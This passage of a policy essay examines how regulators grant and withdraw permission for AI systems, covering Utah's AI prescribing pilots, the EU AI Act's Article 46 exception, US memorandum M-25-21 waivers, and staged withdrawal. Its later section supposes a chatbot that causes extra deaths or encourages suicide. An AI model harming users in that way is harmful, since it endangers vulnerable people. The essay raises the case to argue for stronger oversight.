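On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The board is only advisory, and the state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explained that a physician was still approving every renewal and that officials could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Physician approval was a fair reason to continue at that stage, but it will no longer apply when the AI renews prescriptions without prior approval. Bressman's *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) called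 the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook".

Nolla's contract has some good terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants permission for 12 months and bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI. The company also can't advertise the pilot as a state endorsement, and it may share data with outside auditors the state has vetted.

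Parts of the state's general process are weaker. An agreement can give a company time, such as 30 days, to correct a violation without an immediate penalty, which is reasonable for a late report but not for a dangerous prescription. The company must also report on the benefits by the eleventh month and can use the same report to ask for an extension, so an independent team should write the part about benefits.

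Utah can waive only its own laws, not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review.

### Laws that let a safety claim relax the usual checks

Some laws let an agency skip or postpone checks because a system is said to be urgently needed. The European Union and the United States both have such an exception for AI, and neither exception requires a study comparing people with and without the system.

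The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use. Companies often do this assessment themselves, checking that the system meets the Act's requirements for things like accuracy, risk management and human oversight. Under the exception reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 46*, a national market surveillance authority may allow a specific system before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life and health. The applicant must justify the request, the permission must be temporary, and the assessment must continue without undue delay.

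The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, so the exception changes the timing of the formal assessment but not the requirements themselves. In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities may use a system first and ask for permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using it immediately and discard the results.

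The exception has little practical use yet because companies still have few requirements to be excused from. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed most of them. Leaseurope (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products.

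White House memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, governs how US federal agencies use AI. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. These practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of them for a particular system.

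| | EU AI Act, Article 46 | US memorandum M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A national market surveillance authority | The chief AI officer of the agency that wants to use the system |
| Accepted reason | Exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets | Following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations |
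| Evidence required | A justified request, and the authority's finding that the system meets the technical requirements | A written decision based on a risk assessment of that system in its setting |
| Duration | A limited period while the assessment continues | No set end date, but the officer can revoke the waiver |

The first American ground for waiving testing is a claim of safety benefit. Suppose an agency wants to install an AI weapons detector in its offices, and its officer waives testing because three months without the detector would leave visitors exposed. To justify the waiver, the officer should estimate how many attacks the detector would stop in that time and how many people it would wrongly flag. In a risk assessment, the officer could simply assume that the detector works, which is what the testing would have checked.

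The European version is stricter because a separate authority decides and the permission is temporary. An American agency could voluntarily add similar protections by asking outsiders to review the risk assessment and setting an expiry date. It should never use urgency as a reason to waive monitoring, since a system deployed without testing needs more monitoring.

### Why permission is hard to withdraw

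People who are protected by a system's withdrawal never find out that it would have harmed them, while its users know what they have lost. If a chatbot comforts 10,000 users and causes five extra deaths a year, thousands may protest its withdrawal, but nobody can identify the five people saved each year. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, little more than a year after releasing it, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

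The alternative may also be gone if staff have moved to other work. Withdrawal could then cause more harm in the first month than leaving a mildly harmful system in place. A developer can use this argument to keep almost any established product in use, however weak the original evidence for it.

The cap on users should therefore depend partly on how many people other services could take back. If 100 clinicians can each take on 25 chatbot users a week, they can absorb 10,000 in four weeks, but 200,000 would take 80 weeks. The regulator should also require hospitals to keep the old service running for some patients. In the specimen, the waiting hospitals do this for the first two years.

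An expiry date helps because permission ends unless somebody renews it. Accelerated approval has no such date, so the FDA has to act to end approval of a drug that patients and doctors already use. The date only works if users know about it, so the chatbot's maker should tell them at sign-up that access may end and who would help them if it does.

A regulator can also withdraw permission in steps. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* asks applicants how they would return to an earlier phase if results got worse. An AI that had been prescribing alone could go back to needing a physician's approval, and patients would keep their access. For the chatbot, the regulator could first block new users, then have clinicians phone existing users before their accounts close. If the chatbot were encouraging suicide, it would have to shut down the same day,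 so the clinicians would need to be ready before the permission began.
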